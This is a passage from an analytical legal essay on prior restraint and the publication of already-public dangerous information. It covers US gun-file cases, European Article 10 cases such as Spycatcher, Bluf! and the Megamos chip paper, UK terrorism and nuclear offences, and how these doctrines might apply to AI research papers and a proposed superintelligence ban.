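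The ban on links was harder to justify. A link gives a location, as a printed address does, but clicking it can also fetch the file. Kaplan worried that people might stop linking to any page that could contain something unlawful. He therefore required clear and convincing evidence that the people responsible for a link knew the program was there, knew that nobody could lawfully offer it, and kept the link in order to spread it.

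The appeals court upheld the ban on Corley's links without deciding whether the First Amendment requires a test that strict. It distinguished a link from a newspaper report that gives the address of a shop selling obscene books. The authorities can stop the shop before it sells many copies, but a linked file can spread around the world before anyone acts.

### Printable guns, from Texas to New Jersey

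Cody Wilson founded Defense Distributed, a Texas company that publishes files for making guns. In May 2013 it released the design of the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol. Within days the State Department wrote to Wilson that the files might be technical data under the arms regulations, and told him to remove them until it decided. According to the Washington Free Beacon's *Judge Denies Injunction in 3D Printed Gun Pioneer's Suit*, the department objected that people outside the United States could obtain the files. Wilson complied, but by the company's account, visitors had already downloaded its files millions of times, and other websites kept copies online.

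The company sued in 2015, and a trial judge refused to let it repost the files while the case continued. The Fifth Circuit upheld that decision in 2016 without deciding whether the files were speech. The two judges in the majority compared the possible mistakes, much as Warren had done in the case against *The Progressive*. They reasoned that wrongly keeping files offline would delay the company, while new files wrongly allowed online could never be taken back.

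Judge Edith Jones, dissenting, thought the State Department was licensing speech without the necessary safeguards. *Is Code Protected Speech?*, an essay on the website of a University of Richmond law journal, leaves open whether the majority was showing restraint or avoiding the issue when it did not address such concerns.

In June 2018 the federal government settled. The State Department agreed to change its rules to allow publication, and to give the company written permission in the meantime. The Hill's *Judge blocks gun control groups’ lawsuit to stop downloadable 3D-printed guns* called the settlement an abrupt reversal, because the government had argued until recently that the designs endangered national security.

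Downloads resumed in late July. Eight states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing among other things that the department had skipped a required procedure. Judge Robert Lasnik in Seattle halted the downloads on 31 July (Fortune, 2018) and extended the block four weeks later (Vanian, 2018, *3D-Printed Gun Blueprints Aren’t Allowed Online, Federal Judge Rules*). From August to November, the company mailed the files to customers on USB drives and memory cards instead.

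In 2020 the federal government tried again by moving the files from the arms regulations to the Commerce Department's export rules. Another Seattle judge blocked the change, as the Washington State Office of the Attorney General announced. The Ninth Circuit lifted his order in 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. The files have been under the Commerce Department's rules since then.

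In July 2018 New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue the company under state law for public nuisance and negligence. That November the legislature made it a crime to distribute certain files to anyone in the state who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The law covers computer-aided design files and other code, stored as a digital model, that someone "may" use to program a 3D printer to make a gun or gun part. Josh C explains in *Defense Distributed Takes New Jersey 3D-Printing Case to Supreme Court* that a 2022 amendment raised this to a second-degree crime. Such crimes normally carry five to ten years in prison. Since 2020 the company has screened its customers and refused unlicensed people in New Jersey.

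Shipp, who heard the company's challenge to this law, noted that it did not appear to stop anyone from discussing the best way to print a gun or handing out a sheet of instructions. He read the law as applying only to digital instructions that can program a printer.

### The Third Circuit's test

Shipp dismissed the case in 2023 because the complaint did not describe the files well enough for him to tell whether they expressed anything. He invited the company to add details, but it appealed instead. On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, agreed with Shipp. Writing for three judges, Krause (2026), in *Opinion of the Court*, held that the First Amendment can cover code but that judges cannot assume it does, because code is "inherently functional". Purely functional code, with no expressive purpose or use, falls outside the First Amendment.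 A person who claims protection must show that the law burdens a use of the code that communicates ideas. Krause listed five things for a judge to consider:

1. The technical nature of the code, such as whether it is source code or object code.
2. How people use it in practice.
3. Who is communicating with whom, such as a programmer with another person or a person with a machine.
4. Whether its purpose is to perform a task, to express an idea, or both.
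5. What it communicates, if anything.

Krause did not explain how much weight each factor carries, but she clearly rejected *Junger*. She wrote that playing or composing music is always expressive, while code can perform a task that expresses nothing. She thought the Sixth Circuit had protected all source code because someone might use it to communicate, whereas the judges in *Bernstein* had looked at how cryptographers actually used it. She cited the law professor Orin Kerr's example that robbing a bank is an instructive way to teach bank robbery, but nobody has a First Amendment right to do it.

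The company also argued that its files were protected because they were information, and relied on *Bartnicki*, the case about the illegally recorded telephone call. Krause answered that the callers in *Bartnicki* were discussing a public issue, and that people passed on the recording so that others would know what they had said. She instead compared code to navigation charts, which courts have treated as products. This comparison is weaker, because the chart cases concerned whether a publisher must pay when an error in a chart contributes to a crash, not whether a state may ban an accurate chart.

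The company lost because its complaint was vague. It listed file formats without explaining which files could program a printer, how people used them or what ideas they conveyed. The judges could not rule out that some of the files about the Liberator described the pistol's history, which the statute does not restrict. The company asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value, but Krause gave this general claim no weight because no facts supported it.

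The Third Circuit therefore did not decide whether files for printing guns are purely functional. Wilson complained to Courthouse News that the court had purposely evaded the question. New York Law Journal's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution* (2026) goes beyond the ruling, arguing that the court's logic "fully applies" to code for printing guns. It is an opinion piece, republished by Everytown Law, a gun-control group's legal arm. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) presents the decision as an opportunity for technology companies if they can persuade judges that their code is expressive.

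The judges also left open the issues that matter most for files already in circulation, including what level of scrutiny the statute must pass, whether it discriminates by content, and whether it is a prior restraint. Shipp had doubted that it was a prior restraint, because it punishes people after they distribute a file. Neither court decided whether the state still has a good reason to punish distribution after millions of downloads. Shipp mentioned the downloads and the copies on other websites only as background.

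### CTRLPew's pistol frame

A Florida judge adopted the five factors two weeks later. In early February, California officials had sued several publishers of gun files, including the Gatalog Foundation and a Florida company called CTRLPew. San Francisco accused Gatalog of making its code available to anyone and encouraging people to defy gun laws. CTRLPew responded by suing the officials in Florida. It called its guides, photographs and design files "expressive works", according to Bloomberg Law's *Bonta ‘Ghost Gun’ Blueprint Suit Draws First Amendment Challenge* (2026).

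In *CTRLPew v. Chiu*, decided on 27 February, the judge found the Third Circuit's approach persuasive. He refused CTRLPew temporary protection because it had not pleaded enough facts for him to apply the factors, according to Defense Distributed's petition to the Supreme Court.

CTRLPew rewrote its complaint with those factors in mind. CTRLPEW's *First Amended Complaint* (2026) states that its designer's models contain shapes but no machine commands or printer settings. A user must run separate software to create the printer's instructions. The company compares the models to image files and says most people just rotate them on a screen, study the design and look for hidden jokes. One model is a pistol frame with a cartoon of Josh Shapiro, the governor of Pennsylvania, and the words "Cereal Number 1". The company also objects that it posted its material publicly online years before parts of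 California's law took effect.

These details answer the Third Circuit's questions, but they also show a weakness in its test. A designer can engrave a political joke on a pistol frame without making the gun less usable. A judge would then have to work out whether the state objects to the joke or the gun. Judges already ask that question after accepting that the First Amendment applies, when they decide whether a law is content-neutral.

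### Whether function matters before or after coverage

In August 2026 Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to choose between *Junger* and the Third Circuit's rule. New Jersey at first declined to respond, but filed its opposition on 25 November after the Court requested a response. The docket, U.S. Supreme Court's *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026), showed nothing later as of 2 December, so the justices had not yet announced whether they would hear the case. They could also take only the petition's other question, whether the case should have gone back to Texas, without deciding the dispute about code.

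The company's best argument is that deciding whether the First Amendment covers a file should be only the first step. Threats and incitement have harmful effects too, but the Supreme Court treats them as speech and then decides when a state may punish them. If judges consider a file's function at that later step, the government has to explain its reasons and support them. The company objects in its petition that, under the Third Circuit's rule, publishers may have to explain an unfamiliar technology in expert detail before the government has to justify anything.

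The best argument for considering function first is that software now controls ordinary machines. Shipp's examples were a robot lawnmower and an automatic vacuum cleaner. If the First Amendment covered all code, a manufacturer could demand constitutional review of a safety rule for either one. Krause raised similar concerns about laws against ransomware and lawsuits over defective software. The New York Law Journal piece applies this reasoning to gun files, arguing that their main and perhaps only purpose is to let anyone make a gun, so a state that restricts them is controlling manufacture rather than ideas.

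This argument is strong for people who run code but weaker for people who publish it. Unlike a safety rule for lawnmowers, which limits what a machine may do, New Jersey's law limits what one person may give to another, and some recipients will study the file without printing anything. States can still win if judges consider function later in their analysis, as *Corley* shows. For publications, the order of analysis in *Junger* seems better, with an exception for cases like *Vartuli*, where the seller did not want customers to think about what the program told them.

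The order also determines whether earlier publication matters. A judge who applies intermediate scrutiny has to ask what a restriction still achieves, which is harder for the government to show when thousands of people already have the file. If the judge decides at the outset that the First Amendment does not cover the code, the government does not have to show this under the First Amendment.

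## How courts and rules outside the United States treat public information

In Europe, judges usually have to ask what a ban on publication would achieve. The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including Britain and every member of the European Union. Its Article 10 protects the freedom to receive and pass on "information and ideas", and governments must justify any interference with that freedom.

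### The Convention's test

The government must show three things:

1. The law provided for the restriction, and people could find the rule and roughly foresee how a court would apply it.
2. The restriction served one of the aims that Article 10 lists, such as national security, public safety, preventing crime or protecting information received in confidence.
3. The restriction was "necessary in a democratic society", meaning that it met a pressing social need and went no further than its aim justified.

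Governments can usually satisfy the first two conditions in secrecy cases, so most of the argument is about necessity. National courts decide first. A publisher who loses there can complain to the European Court of Human Rights, which allows national authorities some latitude but makes the final decision.

The European Convention on Human Rights permits prior restraints more readily than the First Amendment does. In *Observer and Guardian v. the United Kingdom* (1991), the majority of the European Court of Human Rights held that Article 10 does not forbid them outright. The majority said they require "the most careful scrutiny" because news loses its value quickly, but unlike American courts, it did not presume them invalid. Judge De Meyer, joined by four colleagues, would have prohibited them in peacetime.

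### *Spycatcher* before and after its publication abroad

That case arose from the memoirs of Peter Wright, a senior officer in MI5, Britain's domestic security service, until 1976. He later moved to Australia and wrote *Spycatcher*, which described MI5's methods and accused its officers of burglary, illegal bugging and a plot against a Labour prime minister. In 1985 the British government sued in New South Wales to stop the book. In June 1986 *The Observer* and *The Guardian* printed short articles about the coming trial that mentioned some of the allegations, most of which had already appeared in other books or on television. Within a week the government had obtained injunctions in England against both newspapers.

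The government relied on the English law of confidence, under which a person who receives information knowing that an insider has leaked it owes the same duty of secrecy as the insider. Courts could therefore treat the newspapers much as American courts treat a former CIA officer, even though the newspapers had never promised secrecy. The test for stopping publication before trial, taken from a patent case, was also fairly easy to meet. The government needed a real prospect of winning at trial and had to persuade the judge that waiting would do less harm than publishing. The judge, Millett, reasoned that if he refused the order, the newspapers could destroy the secrecy before trial. The final version of his order let them quote what certain earlier books and broadcasts had attributed to Wright.

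After *The Independent* summarised the book in April 1987, the Court of Appeal ruled that any newspaper, even one not named in the injunctions, could be in contempt if it published the material intending to defeat them. In practice, the injunctions then bound all the British media. An American injunction would not have bound newspapers acting on their own.

*Spycatcher* came out in the United States on 14 July 1987, and nearly all of some 715,000 copies had sold by October. The British government had been advised that it could not win a case there. People in Britain ordered the book from American shops by telephone, and the government did not ban imports because it thought a ban would not work. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, still voted three to two on 30 July to keep the injunctions in force. The majority wanted to preserve the government's claim until the trial and to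 discourage other officers from writing memoirs. Lord Bridge, a former head of the commission that investigated security failures, dissented because he thought it was "manifestly too late" to protect the information. He warned that the country was moving towards totalitarian censorship.

The Lords lifted the injunctions in October 1988, after the trial. They held that an outsider's duty of confidence ends when the information becomes available to the general public, even without an official release, and that the government must also show that disclosure would harm the public interest. This is much more generous than the rule in *Knopf*, but it helps only outsiders. Wright still owed a lifelong duty of secrecy, and the trial judge said the government could have stopped him from publishing the book in Britain. *The Sunday Times* also had to give up its profits from an extract it had printed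 two days before the American edition appeared, because the material was still confidential then.

The Strasbourg judges treated the American publication as the turning point. By 14 votes to 10, they accepted the injunctions for the year before it. Nobody yet knew exactly what the book would contain, and the judges thought a former insider could do damage even through details that looked unimportant separately, which is a version of the mosaic argument. They unanimously rejected the injunctions from 30 July 1987 onwards. By then the government was trying to protect MI5's reputation and deter other authors, rather than protect secrets, and the judges did not think this justified silencing newspapers that had played no part in publishing the book.

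A government trying to suppress dangerous instructions that are already public could argue that suppression still serves its original aim, because each new copy might reach someone who would use them. In *Spycatcher*, the European Court of Human Rights accepted that a few imported books are different from mass publication in the press. It gave the difference little weight, but it was considering allegations of official misconduct, which newspapers have a strong claim to report. The claim to publish bare instructions for making a weapon would be weaker, so the ruling probably protects their publication less than it protects journalism.

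### A secret report sold in the street

In 1987 *Bluf!*, a left-wing weekly in Amsterdam, obtained a confidential report that the Dutch security service had written six years earlier. On 29 April, before the issue containing the report was distributed, an investigating judge had the whole print run seized. The police apparently left the printing plates on the presses. The staff reprinted the issue overnight and, by their own count, sold 2,500 copies the next day to crowds celebrating the Queen's birthday. The authorities let the sales go ahead because they feared a riot.

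Prosecutors charged nobody, but in 1988 a Dutch court formally withdrew the issue from circulation, so the publisher could not recover the seized copies. The Dutch Supreme Court upheld the decision, reasoning that a secret may still need protection after someone has made it public. The European Court of Human Rights unanimously disagreed in *Vereniging Weekblad Bluf! v. the Netherlands* (1995). It found that withdrawing the issue was no longer necessary because many people had bought the report and could pass it on, and the media had discussed it.

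In defending the seizure, the head of the security service had conceded that the separate items were probably no longer state secrets, but argued that together they showed how much the service knew and how it worked. The judges cited his concession, the report's age and its low secrecy marking as reasons to doubt that the report was sensitive enough to suppress. They did not say that a compilation of such items can never be secret.

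The Dutch government also objected that a ruling for *Bluf!* would mean that "crime pays", because the publisher was relying on publicity it had created itself. Judge Kaplan had the same worry when he banned the DVD program in New York. The Strasbourg judges answered that the Netherlands could have prosecuted the people responsible. They also left open whether the original seizure was lawful. A European government is therefore most likely to succeed in defending an order if it was made before publication, and may still be able to punish the publisher afterwards.

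### Two papers about flawed chips

Article 10 also matters when a company, rather than a government, asks a judge to stop publication. Researchers at Radboud University in the Netherlands were involved in two such cases, which ended differently.

In 2008 researchers found serious flaws in the Mifare Classic, a wireless chip used in Dutch public transport cards and London's Oyster card. The manufacturer, NXP, sued to stop their paper, which was due to appear at a conference in Spain that October. In July a judge in Arnhem refused to block it, ruling that freedom of expression covered the article and that a democratic society has a great interest in the publication of scientific results, as Radboud University Nijmegen (2008) reported. According to Communications of the ACM (2013), a computing magazine, he also found that the researchers had acted carefully in telling NXP about the flaws.

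The other case concerned Megamos Crypto, a chip in car keys. The engine will not start unless an immobiliser in the car recognises the chip. Roel Verdult, Flavio Garcia and Baris Ege found several ways to defeat the system and warned the chip's manufacturer in November 2012. They planned to present their paper in Washington in August 2013, at a conference run by USENIX, an association of computing researchers. Volkswagen heard about the paper in May 2013. It could sue in London because Garcia had recently moved to the University of Birmingham.

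The researchers had taken the secret algorithm from Tango Programmer, a program sold by a Bulgarian company. The material had apparently been on the internet since 2009, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Researchers stopped from revealing key to bypassing car key encryption*. Verdult, Garcia and Ege (2015) explain in *Dismantling Megamos Crypto* that to read the algorithm, they still had to decompile the software, which means turning its machine instructions back into something people can follow. They knew of no public document that described the cipher.

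On 25 June 2013 Mr Justice Birss granted Volkswagen an interim injunction. English law generally lets people buy a product and work out its secrets. But York University's *Volkswagen v Garcia et. al*, a law student's note on the case, says Birss thought this case was different because Volkswagen had raised real doubts about whether Tango Programmer was legitimate. If its makers had obtained the algorithm improperly, researchers with reason to suspect the impropriety could also owe a duty of confidence, like the newspapers in *Spycatcher*.

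The test for an injunction had become stricter since then. Under the Human Rights Act 1998, a judge should not normally stop a publication before trial unless the claimant will probably win. Birss thought Volkswagen or Thales, which had designed the algorithm, would probably win. He recognised "the high value of academic free speech" but gave more weight to the security of millions of cars.

Communications of the ACM doubts that Volkswagen would have won in the Netherlands. It also reports that Robert Carolina and Kenneth Paterson of Royal Holloway, University of London, thought Birss had misunderstood the basic principles of cryptography. One is that a good security system should remain safe even when everyone knows its algorithm, because only the key needs to be secret. On that view, the manufacturer was responsible for the flaw, and blocking the paper did not fix it.

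Differences in the facts partly explain why the two rulings differ. The Radboud team had worked out the Mifare algorithm by studying how cards and readers communicate, so NXP could not argue that it came from a suspect program. An English judge might have allowed that paper too. Birss also had a practical reason for caution, since a company cannot replace the chips in millions of car keys in a few weeks.

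The judge's injunction would have protected drivers only if thieves did not already know the method, which was uncertain. Verdult and colleagues began their work after police told them about unexplained car thefts that officers suspected involved electronic diagnostic devices. Nobody showed that those devices exploited the same flaws, but if they did, the injunction kept the explanation from car owners and security engineers while thieves went on using the method.

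The order barred the authors, their universities and anyone who helped them from publishing the key sections, according to USENIX's *Fully supports authors of academic paper barred from publication* (2013). The authors withdrew the paper. A London judge had in effect kept it out of an American conference's proceedings because one of its three authors lived in England. Verdult gave a talk without the paper's technical core.

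The paper appeared in August 2015, in a supplement to the 2013 proceedings. Volkswagen agreed to publication after the authors removed one sentence describing part of the chip's calculations, according to The Truth About Cars' *Volkswagen Sued Researchers To Hide Key Hacking Flaw* (2015). The researchers had refused Volkswagen's request for a redacted version in 2013. IEEE Spectrum noted that redaction would have required a second peer review and probably made them miss the conference. The small cut suggests that the injunction had covered far more than it needed to, though Volkswagen may simply have had less reason to fight after two years. Because of the agreement, no full trial tested Birss's view of the law.

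### Possessing public information in Britain

British criminal law can punish people for merely having instructions that are freely available. Section 58 of the Terrorism Act 2000 makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information "likely to be useful" to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. In 2019 Parliament extended the offence to viewing such material online and raised the maximum sentence from 10 to 15 years. The prosecution does not have to prove that the defendant wanted to help a terrorist.

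The House of Lords set the limits of section 58 in *R v G* (2009). G was a prisoner with schizophrenia who collected information about explosives and said he did it to annoy the prison staff. The Lords held that the information must, by its nature, be meant to give practical help to a terrorist, so that possessing it calls for an explanation. This covers a bomb manual, even if a bank robber would find it equally helpful, but not a railway timetable that a bomber might use. Public availability is no defence in itself, because the offence depends on what the information is for.

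A reasonable excuse is still a defence. Once there is some evidence of one, the prosecution must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. The Lords held that wanting to annoy prison officers was not a reasonable excuse. Since 2019 the Act has expressly recognised journalism and academic research as reasonable excuses, but police may arrest someone before anyone has considered the excuse. In 2008 officers held Rizwaan Sabir, a student at the University of Nottingham, for several days over an al-Qaeda training manual he had downloaded for his research. The US Justice Department had published the manual on its website. The police released him without charge and later paid him £20,000.

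Section 58 also covers publishers, since anyone who publishes a manual has normally possessed it. Terence Brown sold discs of instructions for bombs and poisons that he had copied from the internet. A jury convicted him in 2011, and the Court of Appeal rejected his argument that freedom of expression gave him a reasonable excuse. Under the American bomb-making statute, prosecutors would also have had to prove that he had criminal intent or knew of a customer's plans.

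This approach avoids guessing what a publisher secretly wanted, a practice Volokh sees as a weakness of American law. It may help the police stop a person who is preparing an attack, but it also puts curious readers at risk of prison for opening a page that millions of others can open. It is a poor way to keep information out of circulation because it does nothing to remove the page.

### Britain's nuclear disclosure offences

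Parliament created two further offences in the Anti-terrorism, Crime and Security Act 2001, three months after the September 11 attacks. Section 79 makes it a crime to disclose anything that "might prejudice the security" of a nuclear site or nuclear material, if the person intends that result or is reckless about it, meaning they know of the risk and unreasonably take it anyway. Section 80 lets ministers prohibit disclosures about uranium enrichment, and they did so in 2004. Both offences carry up to seven years in prison.

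Section 79 applies to everyone, including people who have never worked in the nuclear industry, and it has no exemption for public information. Earlier publication still matters, because a prosecutor would struggle to show that repeating a well-known fact might make a power station less secure. A prosecutor could have a stronger case against a compilation, for example if a campaigner matched published guard rotas with published delivery dates and showed when a site was poorly defended. American officials could not classify her work, but in Britain she could be prosecuted if she knew that the comparison might help an attacker and had no good reason to take the risk.

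The offence is narrower than the American category of Restricted Data in one respect, because it depends on whether a disclosure might harm nuclear security, not on whether the information falls within a listed subject. A paper on bomb physics might be Restricted Data in the United States without endangering any British nuclear site.

### Public technology in European and Chinese export rules

Export rules usually give public information a clearer exemption than criminal law does. The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation keeps the exemption for technology and software "in the public domain". Ron Fouchier had relied on this exemption in his bird flu case, which showed that it may do little to help an author who is publishing something for the first time. Copyright does not count as a restriction on further dissemination, so a program can qualify even if its licence sets conditions on copying. The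 exemption also covers encryption software, on which the United States has kept some extra conditions. A separate exemption covers the minimum information needed for a patent application.

China may soon adopt a similar exemption for AI. On 16 October the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne (October 2026), in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, reported that the draft exempts technology already public through papers or open-source releases and lets foreigners use Chinese models through websites and apps. Chinese companies had been releasing powerful open-weight models partly to win acceptance abroad. Uren (2026), in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models*, reported in July that Beijing was considering export controls on these models, and he expected the government to grow less comfortable with such releases as the models became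 more dangerous.

The Chinese draft would give open-source exports a simpler licensing procedure. This suggests a developer releasing a listed technology for the first time would still need a licence, while anyone could pass it on afterwards. *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (ChinaTalk, October 2026) reports that exporters of the listed technologies already have to register in advance until the final list takes effect. The wording of the final exemption will matter more in China than it would in Europe, because Chinese courts do not strike down laws for violating freedom of speech. A developer whose release falls outside the exemption has no equivalent of Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights to rely on.

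## Applying the tests to papers and instructions on dangerous AI capabilities

A paper that explains how to give an AI model a dangerous ability is speech, even if a court might decide that the model itself is not. Researchers write such papers for other people to read, dispute and build on. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) argues that American courts would probably protect training algorithms too, because engineers write them as text and discuss them with one another, as Daniel Bernstein did with his encryption program. After the Third Circuit's 2026 ruling on gun files, an author might have to show that people read a training script as well as run it, but would not have to show this for the explanation that comes with the script.

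To stop the paper, a government therefore has to satisfy the First Amendment and needs a law to enforce. No American statute makes AI research secret from its creation, so the question is whether Congress could write one that courts would uphold.

### A scheme to classify AI research

Alex Mark and Aaron Scher consider a scheme in which certain agencies could classify kinds of AI research, including private work, to keep dangerous methods from malicious users and foreign rivals. Publishing classified research would have much the same consequences as publishing other government secrets. Mark was a fellow of the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, and Scher works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies catastrophic risks from AI. On its page about Mark's project, *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), the institute calls the analysis a starting point and says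 the topic is outside its team's expertise.

Mark and Scher say the scheme would lead to "classic" prior restraints, in which the government forbids private people to publish something. They contrast these with "administrative" ones, in which an official grants or refuses a licence. Courts can uphold a licensing scheme if it has safeguards like those in *Freedman*. To defend a ban, the government would have to meet Justice Stewart's test from the Pentagon Papers case by showing that publication will surely cause direct, immediate and irreparable damage.

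The legal standard would depend on how the government enforced the scheme. Mark and Scher point out that the government had already classified the Pentagon Papers, but newspapers still published them. The restraint began when the government went to court. A classification law could instead require researchers to submit papers for review, which would amount to a licence, or it could only punish them after publication. Punishment after publication avoids the presumption against prior restraints, but readers would already have the paper.

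A trial can also make the damage worse, because prosecutors may have to reveal or confirm a secret to prove that someone disclosed it. Mark and Scher note that this is why officials often discipline leakers internally. That would not work against an independent researcher, who has no security clearance or government job to lose.

Proving harm would be the hardest part for the government. Mark and Scher wrote in September 2025 that there had been no demonstration of AI's destructive power comparable to the bomb's, and that a restraint would need "hard evidence". The evidence about what models can do has since become stronger, but proof that models are dangerous does not show that a particular paper will cause damage. A judge would want to know what the paper lets readers do that they could not do before, and how many steps would still separate them from an attack.

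Mark and Scher use *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) to defend the licensing of models, and a government lawyer would probably cite it against a paper as well. In that case, an American group wanted to teach two designated terrorist organisations how to resolve disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court held that Congress could forbid this as material support for terrorism, and the government did not have to show that either organisation was about to attack the United States. The case fits a paper badly, because the Court stressed that the law covered only help given to, or coordinated with, a designated group. It left people free to speak independently, as an author does when posting a paper for everyone.

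Mark and Scher recommend that Congress pass an explicit statute. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court required clear authorisation from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance, and Mark and Scher have no doubt that regulating AI is such a question. The President could not easily rely on the Defense Production Act, because it exists to secure supplies for national defence rather than to keep research unpublished. They also want the statute to include provisions justifying a prior restraint, and they advise Congress to assume that the First Amendment strongly protects AI.

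They also worry that ordinary rulemaking is too slow. The White House can take up to 90 days to review a proposed rule, the public usually gets 30 to 60 days to comment, and a final review can take another 90 days. Together these steps can take eight months, not counting the time an agency needs to draft the rule and answer comments. Congress can exempt an agency from much of this process. But an agency that acts faster will have less time to gather evidence and define what it is banning, and a court would look closely at both the evidence and the definition.

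### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Mark and Scher consider the Atomic Energy Act a reasonable precedent for classifying AI research. Congress could pass a similar statute, which would answer the objection Justices White and Marshall raised in 1971, that Congress had not authorised the injunction. But a statute cannot lower the constitutional standard, so the government would still have to prove the harm.

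The starting point is also very different. Mark and Scher recount that physicists, reportedly led by Leo Szilard, began withholding papers before the government took over atomic research. One unpublished measurement indicated that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists made the same measurement, got it wrong and turned to heavy water, which they could never get enough of. This is good evidence that keeping even one result secret can matter. The American government then built the factories and employed the scientists, so it already held much of the knowledge about making a bomb when Congress passed the first Atomic Energy Act in 1946.

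AI research developed in universities and companies, many of them abroad, and researchers have published much of it. A classification law could not make that published work secret. It could still cover new results, as the physicists' own secrecy did, but it would have to silence people who had never worked for the government or agreed to its rules.

Restricted Data is also a fairly narrow category, and few people outside nuclear weapons and energy work need to publish anything in it. But a method for training AI models may be useful in almost any field, and one that makes a model better at finding security flaws also helps the people who repair them. Congress could more easily defend a law against instructions for one specific dangerous ability than a law covering any advance that makes models more capable, though the general advances may matter most.

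Mark and Scher note that there have been no widely publicised reports of a non-state group possessing a nuclear weapon. Secrecy may have contributed to that, but so did the difficulty of getting plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Someone following instructions for a dangerous AI capability may not need anything as hard to get.

Information about dangerous AI capabilities most resembles nuclear secrets in the irreversible harm it could cause. Nobody can undo the publication of either, and a model that helped someone release a new disease could contribute to deaths on the scale of a nuclear attack. People can partly prevent the damage from other AI abilities, for instance by updating vulnerable software.

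How soon harm could follow depends on what readers need to use the recipe. If it requires a data centre full of specialised chips, the government has time to respond and can control access to the chips. If it works over a weekend on a model that anyone can download, the government has neither advantage. A cheap and reliable AI recipe for mass killing could be a more immediate danger than Howard Morland's article was, because building a hydrogen bomb requires large-scale industry.

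### When a model produces nuclear information

The Atomic Energy Act may already cover some papers about AI. Suppose a safety researcher tests a model by asking it about nuclear weapons, then publishes its answer to prove that the model is dangerous. If the answer contains weapon design data, it is Restricted Data under the born secret reading of the Act, because the definition makes no exception for data that a machine produced from public sources. The researcher could report that the model failed the test, but publishing the answer might be a crime.

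Zhang and Henderson apply the Act to companies that build models. If a model tells a user how to build a nuclear bomb, they think this may amount to communicating Restricted Data. They see a "high chance" of liability even when the model only synthesised public sources. They say the Secretary of Energy or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission could also subpoena a developer to evaluate a model's outputs.

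Zhang and Henderson distinguish between closed and open models. A company that keeps its weights private can filter the model's answers, so perhaps only a particular output would be Restricted Data. Filtering is much harder once people can download the weights. They therefore suggest that the weights of an open model might themselves be born secret from the moment training encoded the information in them. They add that this might apply only to the weights that hold the nuclear information. But those weights may be hard to separate from the rest, so the government would probably have to treat the whole file as secret.

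This is a plausible reading of the definition, but under the Act a developer that meant no harm would be guilty only if it had the required "reason to believe". The developer may not know that its model can produce a particular design, let alone who will ask for it.

Zhang and Henderson reply that Warren applied this requirement loosely, and they point to developers' own warnings. In October 2024, for example, Anthropic said it believed the world was substantially closer to real risks from AI in areas including nuclear weapons. But a general warning about future models does not show that a company knew what a particular model contained.

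A company whose own tests had produced a workable design would be in a much weaker position. This gives developers a reason to avoid testing for the most serious dangers or keep quiet about what they find. Zhang and Henderson want the government to publish clear thresholds and create a regular process for evaluating models, so that smaller developers do not have to depend on private contacts with officials. Both steps would help, especially if the government promised not to use a developer's voluntary test results as evidence against it.

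Zhang and Henderson also put too much weight on the *Progressive* case when they find a "high chance" of liability. Warren's order relied on a concept missing from public sources, so it gives the government little support against a model that only combines published facts. A model's answer may also be wrong, and users have no official confirmation that it is right unless the government tries to suppress it.

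Even if Zhang and Henderson are right, the doctrine does not cover instructions for biological weapons or computer attacks. They argue that federal law may prevent states from making their own rules on nuclear information.

### What the proposed superintelligence ban would cover

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. According to the sponsors' press release, which the Orlando Advocate reprinted as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, the bill would ban AI that exceeds human performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. It would also pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had set safety rules. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* that the pause would apply to systems trained with more than 10^25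 operations.

The bill would also ban systems with any "precursor" trait, meaning one that "could lead to" superintelligence. *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), published in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes the first of six listed traits, the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Reason objects that existing models already qualify. The sponsors gave that objection some support in September, when they said that models can automate research to build smarter AI.

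The bill's bans concern AI systems, and a paper is not a system. Reason reports that the bill would forbid people to develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with a precursor trait, and Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* adds that nobody could acquire or distribute superintelligent systems. A court would probably hesitate to read "develop" as covering someone who only explains a method, because judges read criminal laws narrowly and try to avoid interpretations that raise constitutional problems. An author could still have reason to worry, since the sponsors say the penalties extend to anyone who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the bans.

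The ban would affect authors even if it applied only to systems. Once building a certain model is a crime, deliberately helping someone build it can be a crime too. A researcher could be an accomplice if she sent instructions to a laboratory she knew was building a banned model, in order to help it succeed. A researcher who published a paper openly would have much stronger protection unless prosecutors could prove that she had a criminal purpose, as Paladin conceded it had in the *Hit Man* case.

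The standard of fault is more worrying. Tom's Guide reports that people who recklessly violate the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, even if they have no connection with an AI company. Recklessness is a reasonable standard for a company that ignores warnings about its own model. If prosecutors could apply it to papers, it would endanger ordinary research, because authors know that some reader may apply a useful method to a forbidden purpose. When Congress wrote the law on bomb-making instructions, it required either intent or knowledge of a particular reader's plans.

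Publishing a method for modifying AI models could change the legal status of other people's models. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence to include systems that someone could "easily" modify to match human abilities across a broad range of tasks. Under that wording, a paper showing an easy way to do this might turn a lawful model into a banned one, even though the model itself had not changed.

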